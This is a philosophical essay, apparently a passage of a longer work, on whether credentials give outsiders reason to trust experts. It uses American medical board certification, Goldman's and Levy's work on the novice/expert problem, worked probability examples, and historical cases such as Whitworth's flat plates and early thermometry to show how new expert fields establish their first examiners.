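# Who certifies the certifiers: the regress of credentials and the founding of new expert fields

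## What a credential is and who stands behind it

A credential is a public sign, such as a degree or a certificate, that an institution has judged a person competent. People rely on credentials because they cannot check most specialists' work for themselves. A house buyer, for example, cannot redo a structural engineer's calculations. But the people who issue credentials are specialists too, and the buyer is no better able to check them. Philosophers have worried about this problem since Plato. It is a practical obstacle for founders of new professions, because somebody has to set and mark the first examination before anyone has passed one. The people who now test AI systems for safety are in much the same position.

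American medicine is a convenient example because it has several layers of credentials, and the bodies that issue them publish their rules.

### The chain above one doctor

Suppose a family doctor hears a murmur in a woman's heart and gives her the names of three cardiologists. The patient is a novice in cardiology, meaning that she cannot judge claims in the field from her own knowledge of it. She may still be an expert in another field, such as tax law, in which the cardiologists would be novices.

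All three hold a licence, which is legal permission to practise. A licence reflects minimum standards for diagnosing and treating patients, according to *Licensing Pathways for Internationally Trained Physicians* (2025) from the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), an umbrella body for the boards that certify specialists. States generally require one year of training after medical school. David Price, in *Clarifying the Difference Between Medical Licensure and Board Certification*, describes the licensing requirements as the minimum for the "undifferentiated practice of medicine". Licences help the woman rule out impostors, but a dermatologist holds the same licence as a cardiologist, so she can't use them to find out who knows about hearts.

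She wants evidence of certification, which is a body's statement that a person or product meets a standard. Certification is voluntary and additional to the licence, but it strongly influences decisions about hiring and payment. Heart specialists are certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), because American medicine treats cardiology as a branch of internal medicine. The American Board of Cardiovascular Medicine (2026), which wants to take over that role, concedes that ABIM is still the only recognised certifier in the field. Once certified, a cardiologist can choose how to keep the certificate, and one option is to take a new examination every ten years.

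Under the admission rules of ABMS (2023), a specialty board sets its own certification requirements, selects the members of its own governing body, examines the candidates and issues the certificates. The woman who wondered whether to trust a doctor now has to decide whether to trust the board, and she knows even less about ABIM than about the doctor, whom she can at least meet.

The next layer up is accreditation, a higher body's statement that a certifier, school, laboratory or auditor is fit to do its work. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, for example, accredits the programmes in which American doctors train for a specialty, typically over three to seven years. ABMS does something similar for certifiers, setting standards for certification and deciding which boards to admit as members. It now has 24 member boards, and it counts more than a million doctors with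 an active certificate from at least one of them. ABMS speaks of approval and membership rather than accreditation, but it is doing the same kind of thing, because it does not examine doctors itself and vouches for the boards that do.

In January 2024 five heart societies applied to ABMS for a board of their own, separate from ABIM. In the American College of Cardiology's *A Proposal for the Formation of the American Board of Cardiovascular Medicine* (2024), they answer ABMS's requirements one by one. They had to show, among other things, that cardiology training is distinct from training in other specialties, that the field broadly supported the new board, that they had discussed the split with ABIM, and that they would provide for doctors who trained before accredited programmes existed. An advisory body at ABMS recommends applications for approval, and the ABMS directors decide. ABMS's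 *Admission of New Medical Specialty Boards* (2023) leaves one criterion, whether the doctors in the new board mostly hold medical degrees, to the directors' "sole and absolute discretion".

In February 2025 ABMS refused the application for a new cardiovascular board. The chair of the proposed board insisted, in the American College of Cardiology's *ABMS Denies House of Cardiology's Application to Create New CV Board* (2025), that it had met every criterion. A year later the proposed board was still complaining that ABIM relies on pass/fail knowledge tests that miss much of what a cardiologist does. This is the losing side's account, and ABMS may have had good reasons to refuse. The woman with the murmur cannot tell whether it did, because there are doctors on both sides and the dispute is partly over how to test competence in cardiology, which she would need to know some cardiology to judge.

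### Above the body that recognises boards

Beyond ABMS the chain gets harder to follow. *Controversies in Board Certification*, by Kahale, Ravichandran and Deal, traces ABMS to a meeting in the summer of 1933. Four specialty boards already existed, covering eyes; ear, nose and throat; obstetrics and gynaecology; and skin. Their representatives met delegates from the American Medical Association (AMA), the medical colleges and the state licensing boards, agreed that more boards were on the way, and concluded that a council should oversee them. The council drew its members from the boards, so the boards supplied the people who would decide what counted as a board. ABMS also lists the AMA, the council that accredits training and the federation of state licensing boards among its associate members.

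Governments have some say over credentials through state medical boards, which decide whether a doctor may advertise as "board-certified". Most boards strictly limit the phrase's use. New York refused to allow it for emergency physicians certified by the American Board of Physician Specialties, a rival of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2010.

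In December 2024 Congress told the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals, to recognise a list of certifiers that begins with ABMS's member boards. The provision, in the notes to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, requires a certifier to be a tax-exempt organisation, to define and update standards of knowledge and skill for the specialty, and to enforce a code of conduct. A certifier must also give a "psychometrically valid" assessment, roughly one that testing specialists would accept as measuring what it is supposed to measure, and hold doctors to its requirements both for the first certificate and for keeping it. The Secretary of Defense may add further conditions.

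Most members of Congress are not doctors, which might reassure the woman, but it also makes them novices who had to get their criteria from someone else. ABMS (2025) traces the standards to definitions by the AMA and the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, a body of credentialing specialists. ABMS's *Evaluating Board Certification Programs* (2025) gives the same origin for the definition that Colorado wrote into its medical practice act in 2024. ABMS has an interest here, because rival certifiers compete with its boards for recognition, and it cites this origin in the standards' favour. The wording still supports its account. AMA policy calls for a process for defining "specialty-specific standards for knowledge and skills", and the condition in the federal law is nearly a paraphrase.

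A patient who traces a credential from the doctor to the board, from the board to ABMS, and from ABMS to Congress therefore arrives back at the medical profession. I would not call this worthless, and neither would most patients, because anyone can find out without medical training whether a certifier is tax-exempt or has a code of conduct. But nobody can find out that way whether the examination picks out doctors who are good at treating hearts. Congress did not make better patient outcomes a condition of recognition, though ABMS cites research associating its certificates with them.

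### The novice/expert problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell someone pretending to be a doctor from a real one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can justifiably trust one putative expert over another, and later writers have taken up this version of the problem. He says "putative" because the novice doesn't know whether either of them is an expert.

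Goldman assumes that the novice must remain a novice because time, cost or ability will prevent her from learning cardiology before she has to decide. A cardiologist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions about hearts with his own, but the novice has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too hasty, since a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for believing that the expert has good ones.

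Goldman defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He calls someone who is widely believed to be an expert a reputational expert, who may or may not be a real one. A credential adds to a doctor's reputation whether or not the doctor is a real expert.

Now let one of the woman's cardiologists advise replacing a valve soon, and another advise leaving it alone. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help her choose, without claiming that the list is complete:

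- The arguments each expert gives. She cannot check most of the medical premises, but she may notice that one doctor answers every objection and the other does not.
- Agreement from other experts. She can ask more cardiologists which side they take, though an opinion that someone has simply copied from a colleague adds nothing.
- Appraisals by meta-experts, that is, people whose judgement of who is an expert others rely on. Formal credentials belong here.
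- The experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 paper by Friedberg and colleagues on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did.
- Track records, meaning how often each expert has been right before, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence where she can get it.

### What the certificate is evidence of

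Goldman explains why a credential counts as an appraisal by describing how established authorities award it. They certify trainees when satisfied that the trainees have mastered the methods the certifiers deem fundamental to the field, and that they know, or at least believe, the propositions the certifiers deem its fundamental facts. A credential therefore signals agreement between the certifier and the certified. The woman can infer from the ABIM certificate that her doctor and the examiners agree on the basics of cardiology, but not that their shared view is correct.

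ABMS's own advice fits this reading. One question it suggests asking about any certification programme is whether physicians from the specialty help to develop the standards and assessments. ABMS treats a yes as a merit, which is reasonable because it is hard to think who else could write them. But it means that candidates are assessed against the specialty's current beliefs.

Eder and Brössel, in *Experts*, a survey of the philosophical literature, object that agreement is only part of the explanation. Scholars earn doctorates and publish in research journals by persuading other experts of something new, through fresh evidence, better arguments or a new method, and nobody reaches the highest academic honours by agreeing with everyone. I think the objection holds for research degrees but is much weaker for board examinations, where a candidate who rejects the accepted treatment will presumably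 lose the mark, even if later research proves him right.

Eder and Brössel nonetheless rate credentials as the only strong indicator of expertise that laypeople can readily use, provided the layperson wants only a coarse estimate and trusts, and to some extent understands, the authority behind the credential. The woman with the murmur has trouble with both conditions. The certificate usefully distinguishes her cardiologists from a dermatologist, but if both cardiologists hold it, it cannot help her choose between a new valve and waiting. She probably also knows little about the authority behind it, since most patients could not say what ABIM is.

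Her case leaves two questions open. The first is what the board's certificate is worth to her if she can judge the board no better than the doctor. A sceptic will say it is worth nothing, because each certifier needs another certifier behind it. This argument is called the certification regress. The second question is how a field gets its first examiners, who cannot have been examined in it themselves. Eder and Brössel ask who the computer science experts were in 1953, when the first study programme in the subject began and nobody could yet have a degree in it. American eye, ear and skin specialists had the same difficulty when they set up their boards between 1917 and 1932, as did emergency physicians in the 1970s.

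## Does a credential tell an outsider anything? The regress argument

The sceptic's argument, the certification regress, has five premises:

1. A novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether a practitioner is competent.
2. A credential gives her a reason to trust the practitioner only if she has a reason to trust the body that issued it.
3. She cannot judge that body from her own knowledge either, because it takes competence in a field to recognise competence in it.
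4. Her reason for trusting the body must therefore be another credential, which some further body has given it.
5. The same holds for the further body, and for every body behind that one.

If the premises are true, her search for a certifier she has reason to trust can end in only three ways:

- The chain has no end. Behind every certifier stands another, and she never reaches one that she can trust for its own sake.
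- The chain is a circle. It comes back to a body she has already met, so the certifiers vouch for one another, as two strangers might vouch for each other's honesty.
- The chain stops at a certifier nobody has certified. She has to take this body on faith, and she could have saved herself the trouble by taking the doctor on faith.

The sceptic concludes that no credential gives a novice any reason to trust anyone. When the woman with the heart murmur traced who had certified her doctor's certifiers, the chain led back to where it began. If she had stopped at the first four specialty boards, she would have reached certifiers whom nobody had certified.

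### Only a doctor can test a doctor

Premise 3 goes back to Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), in which Critias tells Socrates that the virtue of temperance is a "science of science", or knowledge of knowledge itself. Someone who had it should be able to tell what other people know. Socrates objects that testing a doctor, for example, means checking whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right, which requires knowing medicine. Someone who knew only about knowledge therefore could not tell a doctor from a person who pretends to be one or wrongly thinks he is one. He could recognise only people who practise his own craft, as craftsmen usually can.

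The testing specialist, who knows how to build a fair examination in any subject, is a modern counterpart of Critias's expert in knowledge. Socrates would point out that such a specialist cannot tell whether the answers on the marking sheet for a cardiology examination are correct. This is a serious limit, but the specialist can still find out, without knowing any cardiology, whether two examiners give the same candidate the same mark and whether anyone ever fails.

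Plato also leaves craftsmen able to judge one another, so on his account cardiologists can at least tell which of their colleagues are competent. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek doctor and sceptic who wrote around 200 CE, argued against this too. He attributed the argument to Anacharsis, a legendary Scythian sage, and Meins (2017) goes through its steps in *Anacharsis in der Diskussion über das Kriterion der Wahrheit*. According to the argument, a layman can't judge an expert, and neither can an expert in a different art. That leaves an expert in the same art, but we would need a standard for deciding which expert is fit to judge his colleagues. The judge now needs judging himself, so the reasoning is circular. Sextus then extends the point to truth in general. Philosophers of rival schools claimed to have a criterion for telling true from false, and Sextus replied that anything used to check the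 criterion would itself need checking, which leads to either a circle or an infinite regress.

Meins regards the attribution to Anacharsis as obviously fictional and probably ironic. Some of Sextus's opponents held that the wise man was himself a criterion of truth, and here the proverbial wise man denies that any criterion exists. In a related saying from Diogenes Laertius's ancient lives of the philosophers, *Vitae philosophorum* (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925), Anacharsis wonders why the Greeks let experts compete in the games but let non-experts award the prizes. Athletics is a poor example for a sceptic, though, because any spectator at a footrace can see who finishes first.

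Sextus's last step is weaker than Plato's. A cardiologist who understands hearts will notice when a colleague talks nonsense about them, even if neither is certified. The circle appears only when the cardiologist has to prove to somebody else that he is fit to judge. This does little to help the woman, who needs that proof, but it means that a field can contain people who recognise competence before it has any certificates.

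### Pushing the question up a level

Goldman lists appraisals by meta-experts among a novice's sources of evidence, which assumes, contrary to premise 3, that a novice can use someone else's judgement of who is competent. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that this "risks pushing the question up a level". To use the appraisal, the novice has to know which meta-experts to trust, which is the kind of problem she wanted the appraisal to solve. People who disagree about the experts are unlikely to agree about the meta-experts.

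Levy draws on disputes in which both sides have excellent credentials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had proposed a ranking in which a doctorate counts for more than a master's degree, active research counts for more than a doctorate alone, and major grants and awards count for more still. The campaigners whom the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call "merchants of doubt", who spread false narratives about climate change and other subjects, could also rank high on this scale. One of their allies was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The campaigners also set up parallel institutions and prizes. They typically did not award degrees and did not need to, since they could always find people with real degrees who were willing to help.

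Levy compares the novice with what philosophers call an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on questions outside her own field. Someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that if trained experts are unreliable outside their fields, a novice who picks the winner of an experts' dispute will do no better, because she would need knowledge of the field to apply any criterion properly.

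This is a strong objection to using credentials to settle disputes between professionals. The woman with the murmur already faces this problem, since both of her cardiologists hold the same certificate. But Levy's examples are all lasting disputes, and he notes that disputes tend not to last where novices can easily assess an expert's record. His sample therefore leaves out most of the ordinary uses of credentials, such as helping a patient avoid a dermatologist who thinks he can do heart surgery.

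### Cognitive islands

Premise 3 is truer of some fields than others. A novice who knows nothing about axes can test an expert axe-thrower by handing him an axe and pointing at a target. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* uses this example to separate fields in which outsiders can find the experts from fields in which they cannot.

He calls a field obvious if an ordinary adult can recognise success in at least one of its results, whether individuals or the field as a whole produce it. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely crash, even though almost nobody outside the field can follow an engineer's calculations. This record gives outsiders grounds to trust the field, and with it the field's own licences and peer review. They can then trust an individual engineer because the field has licensed that engineer. The licence would be worth having even if nobody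 certified the professional association that issued it.

A field is subtle if it offers outsiders no such test. Nguyen suspects that number theory is one, since to his untrained eye a good proof looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. Proof-checking software gives outsiders some evidence, though, so the example is less clear-cut than it looks. Particle physics is subtle too, but nuclear engineers depend on its results, and anybody can tell whether a reactor works. An outsider can trust the engineers on that evidence and then trust the physicists because the engineers do.

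A cognitive island is a field that is both subtle and isolated, meaning that no field with a readable test depends on it. Only someone who already has expertise can find the experts there. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and that philosophy, literary theory and perhaps macroeconomics may also qualify. Some fields are near-islands, where the test is hard to read but not impossible. Nguyen calls these cognitive swamps. High-end finance is one example, and the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that outsiders' difficulty in checking it helps to explain the mortgage crash.

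Michael Cholbi has argued something close to the claim that credentials are worthless on an island, in the case of moral expertise. He reasons that only non-experts need moral advice, and they cannot tell who is qualified to give it, so nobody can use it. Nguyen answers that Cholbi has left out everyone between the complete novice and the complete expert. Trained musicians often ask other musicians for advice. A student who repeatedly comes to see that his adviser's arguments are better than his own has good evidence that the adviser knows more. People with some competence can use it to find people with more, which is useful to anyone assembling a first group of examiners.

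An absolute novice still cannot identify the experts, and whole communities face a second difficulty. Sarah McGrath points out that morality has nothing like an eye examination, a check that all parties accept whatever their opinions. Without one, people with different moral views will choose different experts, and a certificate that one camp respects will mean nothing to the other. Nguyen thinks that like-minded groups on an island may create certificates for internal use, but that a certificate everybody accepts is impossible as long as the groups disagree substantially.

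The internal certificates may also make things worse. People on an island who start out badly mistaken will choose advisers who share the mistake, and the advisers' agreement will make them more confident in it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and emphasises that it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. He is writing about individuals choosing advisers, but a board faces the same danger. Its founders could pick examiners who agree with them, pass candidates who agree with the examiners, and take the growing number of certificate holders as confirmation.

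### When a second endorsement adds nothing

Evidence usually comes in degrees, but the sceptic treats a novice as either having a reason for trust or not. Goldman proved a result about how much evidence each extra endorsement adds when experts agree about a claim, and the algebra is the same when the claim is that a particular doctor is competent.

Call this claim H. When a certifier X endorses the doctor, the novice should revise her confidence according to a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that X would endorse him if H were true, divided by the probability that X would endorse him if H were false. If a second body Y endorses him as well, the combined ratio is

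[P(X endorses | H) ÷ P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses and H) ÷ P(Y endorses | X endorses and not H)].

The left-hand bracket gives the weight of X's endorsement on its own, and Y contributes only through the right-hand one. If Y is a blind follower who endorses everyone X endorses, both probabilities in Y's bracket equal 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the novice should be no more confident than before. Goldman points out that the same can happen when Y is more selective. If Y endorses 80% of the competent people X has endorsed and 80% of the incompetent ones, the bracket is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is again 1. Goldman calls such an endorser a non-discriminating reflector. An example would be a hospital that hired four out of five board-certified applicants, choosing them by the salary they asked for.

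Y's endorsement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to endorse X's choices when they are right than when they are wrong. Y might achieve this by examining the candidates itself, or by checking X's reasons for mistakes and withholding its endorsement when it finds them. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often taken their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third party. American cardiologists seem to support Goldman's view, since most have trained in similar programmes and sat the same board's examination.

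Levy doubts that novices can use this result, because they cannot tell how independent the experts are. Scientists have to rely on one another, and a biologist who accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust is doing nothing wrong. The acceptable amount of reliance varies by field, and only insiders can judge it. Climate sceptics exploit this difficulty by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink. Levy is probably right about scientific opinion, but the independence of certifiers is sometimes easier to judge. If a body's rules grant its certificate automatically to holders of another body's certificate, anyone who reads the rules can see that the second certificate adds nothing to the first.

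### A certificate from a doubtful board

Goldman's method also applies to a chain of certifiers, where each body vouches for the one below it and only the lowest examines the practitioners. The following invented numbers make the sceptic's conclusion easy to test.

Suppose 100 people practise a specialty and 50 of them are competent. A sound board that passes 90% of the competent and 30% of the rest will pass 45 competent people and 15 others. Since 45 of the 60 who pass are competent, a pass raises the novice's confidence that a practitioner is competent from 50% to 75%.

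Now suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the board is a mill, which passes everyone who pays. She should then expect 47 of the competent and 29 of the others to pass, so her confidence that someone who passes is competent should be 47 out of 76, or 62%. A pass should also raise her estimate of the chance that the board is a mill from 40% to 53%, because mills pass more people than sound boards do.

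Then she learns that an accreditor has approved the board, which cuts the chance that it is a mill to 10%. This could happen if the accreditor approved, say, 90% of sound boards and 15% of mills. She should now expect about 45.5 competent people and 18.5 others to pass, which raises her confidence that someone who passed is competent to 71%. An accreditor that approved 80% of sound boards and 80% of mills would be one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors and leave her confidence at 62%.

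| Chance that the board is a mill | Competent candidates who pass | Other candidates who pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 91% | 37% | 71% |
| 40% | 94% | 58% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The accreditor never examines a practitioner. It can change only the novice's estimate of the chance that the board is a mill, and at best it can lower that estimate to zero. She is then back at 75%, the confidence that the board's own test justifies. Accreditation can restore confidence lost to doubts about the board, but going above 75% requires a better test. If an accreditor insists on one, the extra confidence comes from the test.

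A better examination is not enough by itself either. Suppose the board develops a perfect one, which every competent candidate passes and every other candidate fails. If the novice still sees a 40% chance that the board ignores the results and passes everyone, a pass makes her only 71% confident that the candidate is competent, about the same as the mediocre examination did with a good accreditor behind it. The founder of a certification therefore has to make a test that works and give outsiders some reason to believe that the board applies it.

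The sceptic will ask who accredits the accreditor, and we can use the same method to answer him for each of his three endings to the regress. Suppose the novice gives each body in the chain, before anyone vouches for it, a 40% chance of being a mill that approves everything.

If nobody has certified the accreditor, the outsider's confidence after a pass is 66%, compared with 71% if she trusted the accreditor completely and 62% with no accreditor. Adding a second doubtful accreditor above the first raises her confidence to 67%, and it levels off at 68% as more are added. Each new layer adds less than the one below it, so she loses very little by stopping after the first or second.

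A circle gives the novice the least evidence. If the board and the accreditor approve only each other, her confidence rises by less than one percentage point, because two mills would produce the same pair of approvals. The sceptic is nearly right about circles, but he is wrong that an endless chain or an uncertified certifier must leave the novice with no evidence.

### What the novice has to bring

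The sceptic can still fairly object that these calculations assume a bad board is merely useless, when it could also favour the wrong people. Suppose its founders share a mistaken theory, so that it passes 90% of the incompetent, who have learned the theory well, and only 30% of the competent, who keep arguing with it. If the novice thinks there is a 40% chance that the board is backwards in this way, a pass raises her confidence that someone is competent from 50% to only 55%. If she thinks the board is as likely to be backwards as sound, a pass leaves her at 50%.

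An accreditor cannot help her if she is equally unsure about it, since it might be as likely to approve the backwards boards as the sound ones. The same goes for every body above the accreditor. A complete novice on one of Nguyen's islands is in this situation, so the regress argument works for her. However many certificates she collected, she would stay at 50%.

The novice needs some reason other than a certificate to lean toward trusting or distrusting the field. She might know that planes stay up, or she might look at the field's track record if one is available. Premise 4 is false because it leaves out such reasons, and once she has one, certificates begin to give her information. So the argument proves that credentials cannot be a novice's only source of trust, but not that they give her no information.

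Levy can accept most of this, because he thinks people use credentials to extend trust they already have. People who trust certain universities and scientific academies also trust the experts those institutions endorse. The problem, he says, is that their opponents do the same with different institutions. The two sides don't differ in whether they check credentials. Levy gives the example of Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers. Hardly any of them investigate the experts they come across there, and both groups respond sensibly to brief descriptions of those experts from a source they trust.

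The backwards board shows how far apart this can leave people. Suppose one patient thinks there is a 10% chance that the board is backwards, and another thinks there is a 90% chance. Both see the same certificate and reason about it correctly, but the first becomes 70% confident that the doctor is competent and the second only 30%. Telling the second patient to check the doctor's credentials would not help, because he has already checked them and they lowered his confidence. Levy advises novices simply to trust well, and admits that this advice may not be very useful.

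Levy has more hope of improving the signals that people rely on. When towns grew and trade became anonymous, buyers could no longer judge sellers by personal reputation, and governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways of vouching for them. Levy would like to see equivalents for expertise, though he worries that governments or companies might abuse the power to run them.

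A new certification could be one such equivalent, and its founders have an advantage over the people in Levy's examples. He is pessimistic about track records partly because any record that novices could easily read would probably have settled a years-long dispute by now. In a new field, perhaps nobody has tried to collect such a record yet.

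## Finding a check that outsiders can read for themselves

Goldman lists track records last among his kinds of evidence, and his explanation of how a novice can use one also offers a way to end the regress. But someone has to judge whether the past answers in a track record were correct, and a patient who cannot judge her cardiologist's advice today cannot judge the advice he gave other patients last year either.

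### From an eclipse to a profession

Goldman answers that the same statement can be out of a novice's reach at one time and within it at another. His example is the claim that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether this is true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe can go outside and look. His argument then goes as follows:

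1. Someone makes a statement that novices cannot yet judge.
2. Later, novices can see for themselves whether it was true.
3. The same person does this repeatedly and keeps turning out to be right.
4. Novices infer that this person has some knowledge or method that they lack, even if they have no idea what it is.
5. If the proven expert trains other people, novices can infer that the trainees probably have similar knowledge.
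6. The proven expert can also vouch for people he did not train, and novices now have a reason to listen.

The chain of certifiers still ends with people nobody has certified, which is one of the three endings the sceptic described. But the novice does not have to take them on faith, because she has watched them get things right.

Outsiders can check a repair, just as they can check an eclipse prediction. Few of us can say what would fix a broken air conditioner, but we can all tell when it starts blowing cold air again. Goldman applies the same test to illness, and adds that the patient should recover faster than people who had no treatment. The comparison matters because most colds go away on their own.

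The novice also has to rule out luck. Goldman points out that many expert questions have far too many possible answers for guesswork to succeed. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find one workable series of steps among indefinitely many. Yes/no questions are much weaker tests, because a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. If 1,024 people guess, on average one will have a perfect record, and that person is the one who will advertise. A founder who collects records therefore needs to count everybody who took part, including those who gave up.

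Steps 5 and 6 extend the argument from a few proven experts to a whole profession, and they are less secure than the other steps. Goldman concedes that some experts teach better than others or apply stricter standards to their trainees. Suppose a competent teacher produces a competent trainee 90% of the time, and an incompetent teacher does so 30% of the time. If all the founders are competent, 90% of their trainees will be competent, then 84% of the next generation, then 80%, and the share will eventually settle at 75%. It would settle there even if all the founders had been frauds. So after enough generations, a novice can learn nothing about current practitioners from the founders' record, and she needs a more recent one.

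### When the two sides dispute the score

Levy accepts that a novice can compare two mechanics by how well they repair cars, but he thinks maintenance is much harder to judge. If a car's new brake pads work, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In the lasting disputes that interest Levy, "the markers of success themselves are disputed".

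Levy's example is the argument over COVID lockdowns, in which economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the harm an economic slowdown does to health. He reports that researchers still disagree about the evidence from the 2008 recession. One estimate is at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another is more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries. Other researchers find that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. Deaths are about as easy to count as any outcome, so if specialists cannot agree on the count, a novice has little hope of checking their predictions. Some people in such disputes also have an interest in keeping the evidence unclear, as when climate contrarians claim that someone has manipulated the temperature record.

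This seems right for a novice who arrives in the middle of a long quarrel, but the founder of a certification has more options. She can choose questions whose answers nobody disputes, such as how many COVID patients a region's hospitals will admit next month. She can also get both sides to accept the measure before anyone knows whom the result will favor. And she can arrange comparisons that no single customer could run alone. Levy says that judging a mechanic's advice on maintenance would take a large sample of drivers, assigned to mechanics at random. A national body for mechanics could arrange that.

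The weakness of this check is that undisputed questions have to stand in for the disputed ones. Somebody who forecasts next month's hospital admissions well may know little about how a lockdown affects cancer screening over five years. Goldman's inference assumes that the same knowledge lies behind both answers, and Levy could fairly reply that opponents will dispute that assumption. The founder's best defence is to certify only what she tested. A certificate in forecasting admissions will help a hospital manager decide how many beds to prepare, though it will not end the argument over lockdowns.

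Even a complete and undisputed record can mislead a community if its members copy one another. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In the baseline version, the scientists rate one another but base their estimates only on their own tosses. In the other version, they also shift their estimates towards those of the best predictors.

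In a simple model where everyone works on a single problem with six possible answers, the scientists who listened to the best predictors ended up less accurate. Their community was also worse at recognising its real experts, because its members settled too early on the opinions of a few. Though the model is simple, a founder should still take the easy precaution of collecting the first records while the candidates are working separately, and keeping their answers sealed until all have answered.

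### Whitworth's third plate

A founder's field may have no outside result, such as an eclipse, with which to compare anyone's work. Toolmakers in the early nineteenth century had a similar problem with the flat metal plates they needed as a reference for making accurate machines. They could easily test a plate by laying it against one known to be flat, but they had to make the first flat plate without one to compare it with.

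Joseph Whitworth, an English toolmaker, described how he made flat plates in an account reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. He took two plates, as flat as a planing machine could make them, spread a thin coat of colouring on one, and rubbed the other over it. The colour came off in patches that marked the high spots. He scraped these down and repeated the process until the plates matched. But two plates can match without being flat, because one may bulge where the other has a hollow of the same shape. Whitworth therefore made a third plate and worked on all three until every pair matched. If one of the first two bulged and the other was hollow, the third could not fit both.

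The reason is easy to see in symbols. Pick a spot on the plates, and let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces there above a perfect plane, with a hollow counting as negative. Plates A and B touch at that spot if

a + b = 0.

A bump on A and an equally deep hollow on B satisfy this equation, so two plates prove nothing. A third plate adds two more conditions:

a + c = 0 and b + c = 0.

Since b and c must now both equal −a, the condition b + c = 0 becomes −2a = 0. So a is zero, and b and c are too.

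In *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, the toolmaker and writer Charles Holtzapffel tells the workman to fit plates A and B together, using C as the "arbiter" to test them. The workman then fits A to C with B as arbiter, and B to C with A as arbiter, and repeats the cycle several times. Sextus Empiricus thought that reasoning becomes circular when the judge also needs judging. The workman's procedure is circular in this way, but it produces flat plates because every comparison leaves patches of colour on the metal that he did not choose.

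The method can pass plates that aren't flat, as the amateur machinist Jim Ash explains with three sheets of paper in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*. Suppose all three plates have the same slight saddle shape, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. Turning one plate over onto another, like closing a book, brings every high corner down on a low one, so all three pairs match even though none of the plates is flat. The algebra above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a spot always meets the same spot on the other plate. Repeating the comparisons with one plate of each pair turned by 90 degrees reveals the error, because high corners then meet high corners and the plates touch only there.

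Examiners who share a mistaken theory will agree with one another, much as saddle-shaped plates can fit together without being flat. Two plates that bulge in the same way rock when they meet, so a workman finds that error at once, but he has to give one plate a quarter turn to find a shared saddle. The founder needs a similar change of conditions to expose a mistake the examiners share. She could, for example, slip in a few old cases whose outcomes she knows and the examiners don't.

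Holtzapffel advised workshops with three good plates to put one away, handle it as little as possible, and use it to make and correct others, since copying a standard is much less trouble than originating one. The plates in daily use would wear and occasionally need correcting. Goldman's proven experts can similarly save a profession trouble by training and vouching for others, as long as someone checks those people from time to time.

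According to the Linda Hall Library, Whitworth's former employer Henry Maudslay could make surfaces accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. Such methods are not limited to flat plates. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys many techniques for accurately measuring a part's shape without a reference object that someone else has calibrated.

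### How thermometers came to overrule the skin

Plates can be checked by putting them in contact with each other, but temperature has no check as convenient. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang (2004) asks how scientists could test thermometers without relying on thermometers. They had to start with bodily sensation. People first accepted a liquid rising in a tube as a sign of heat because it rose when things felt hotter.

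Putting numbers on the tube was harder. A maker could mark where the liquid stood in melting ice and in boiling water, label these points 0 and 100, and divide the distance between them into equal steps. These steps match equal changes in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms, and to check that, the maker would already have to know the temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives readings for three thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100. When the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. Touch is far too coarse to choose between mercury and alcohol.

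The French physicist Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, since one object cannot have two temperatures at once. He did not try to show that any of them gave the true temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled with gas at different densities differed by no more than about 0.3°C.

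Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove one correct, because instruments that agree may all be wrong. Chang therefore does not credit him with fully escaping the circle. A certifying board can run the same kind of test by having two examiners mark the same candidate. If the marks differ widely, something is wrong with the examination, but if they match, the board has learned only that its examiners are consistent.

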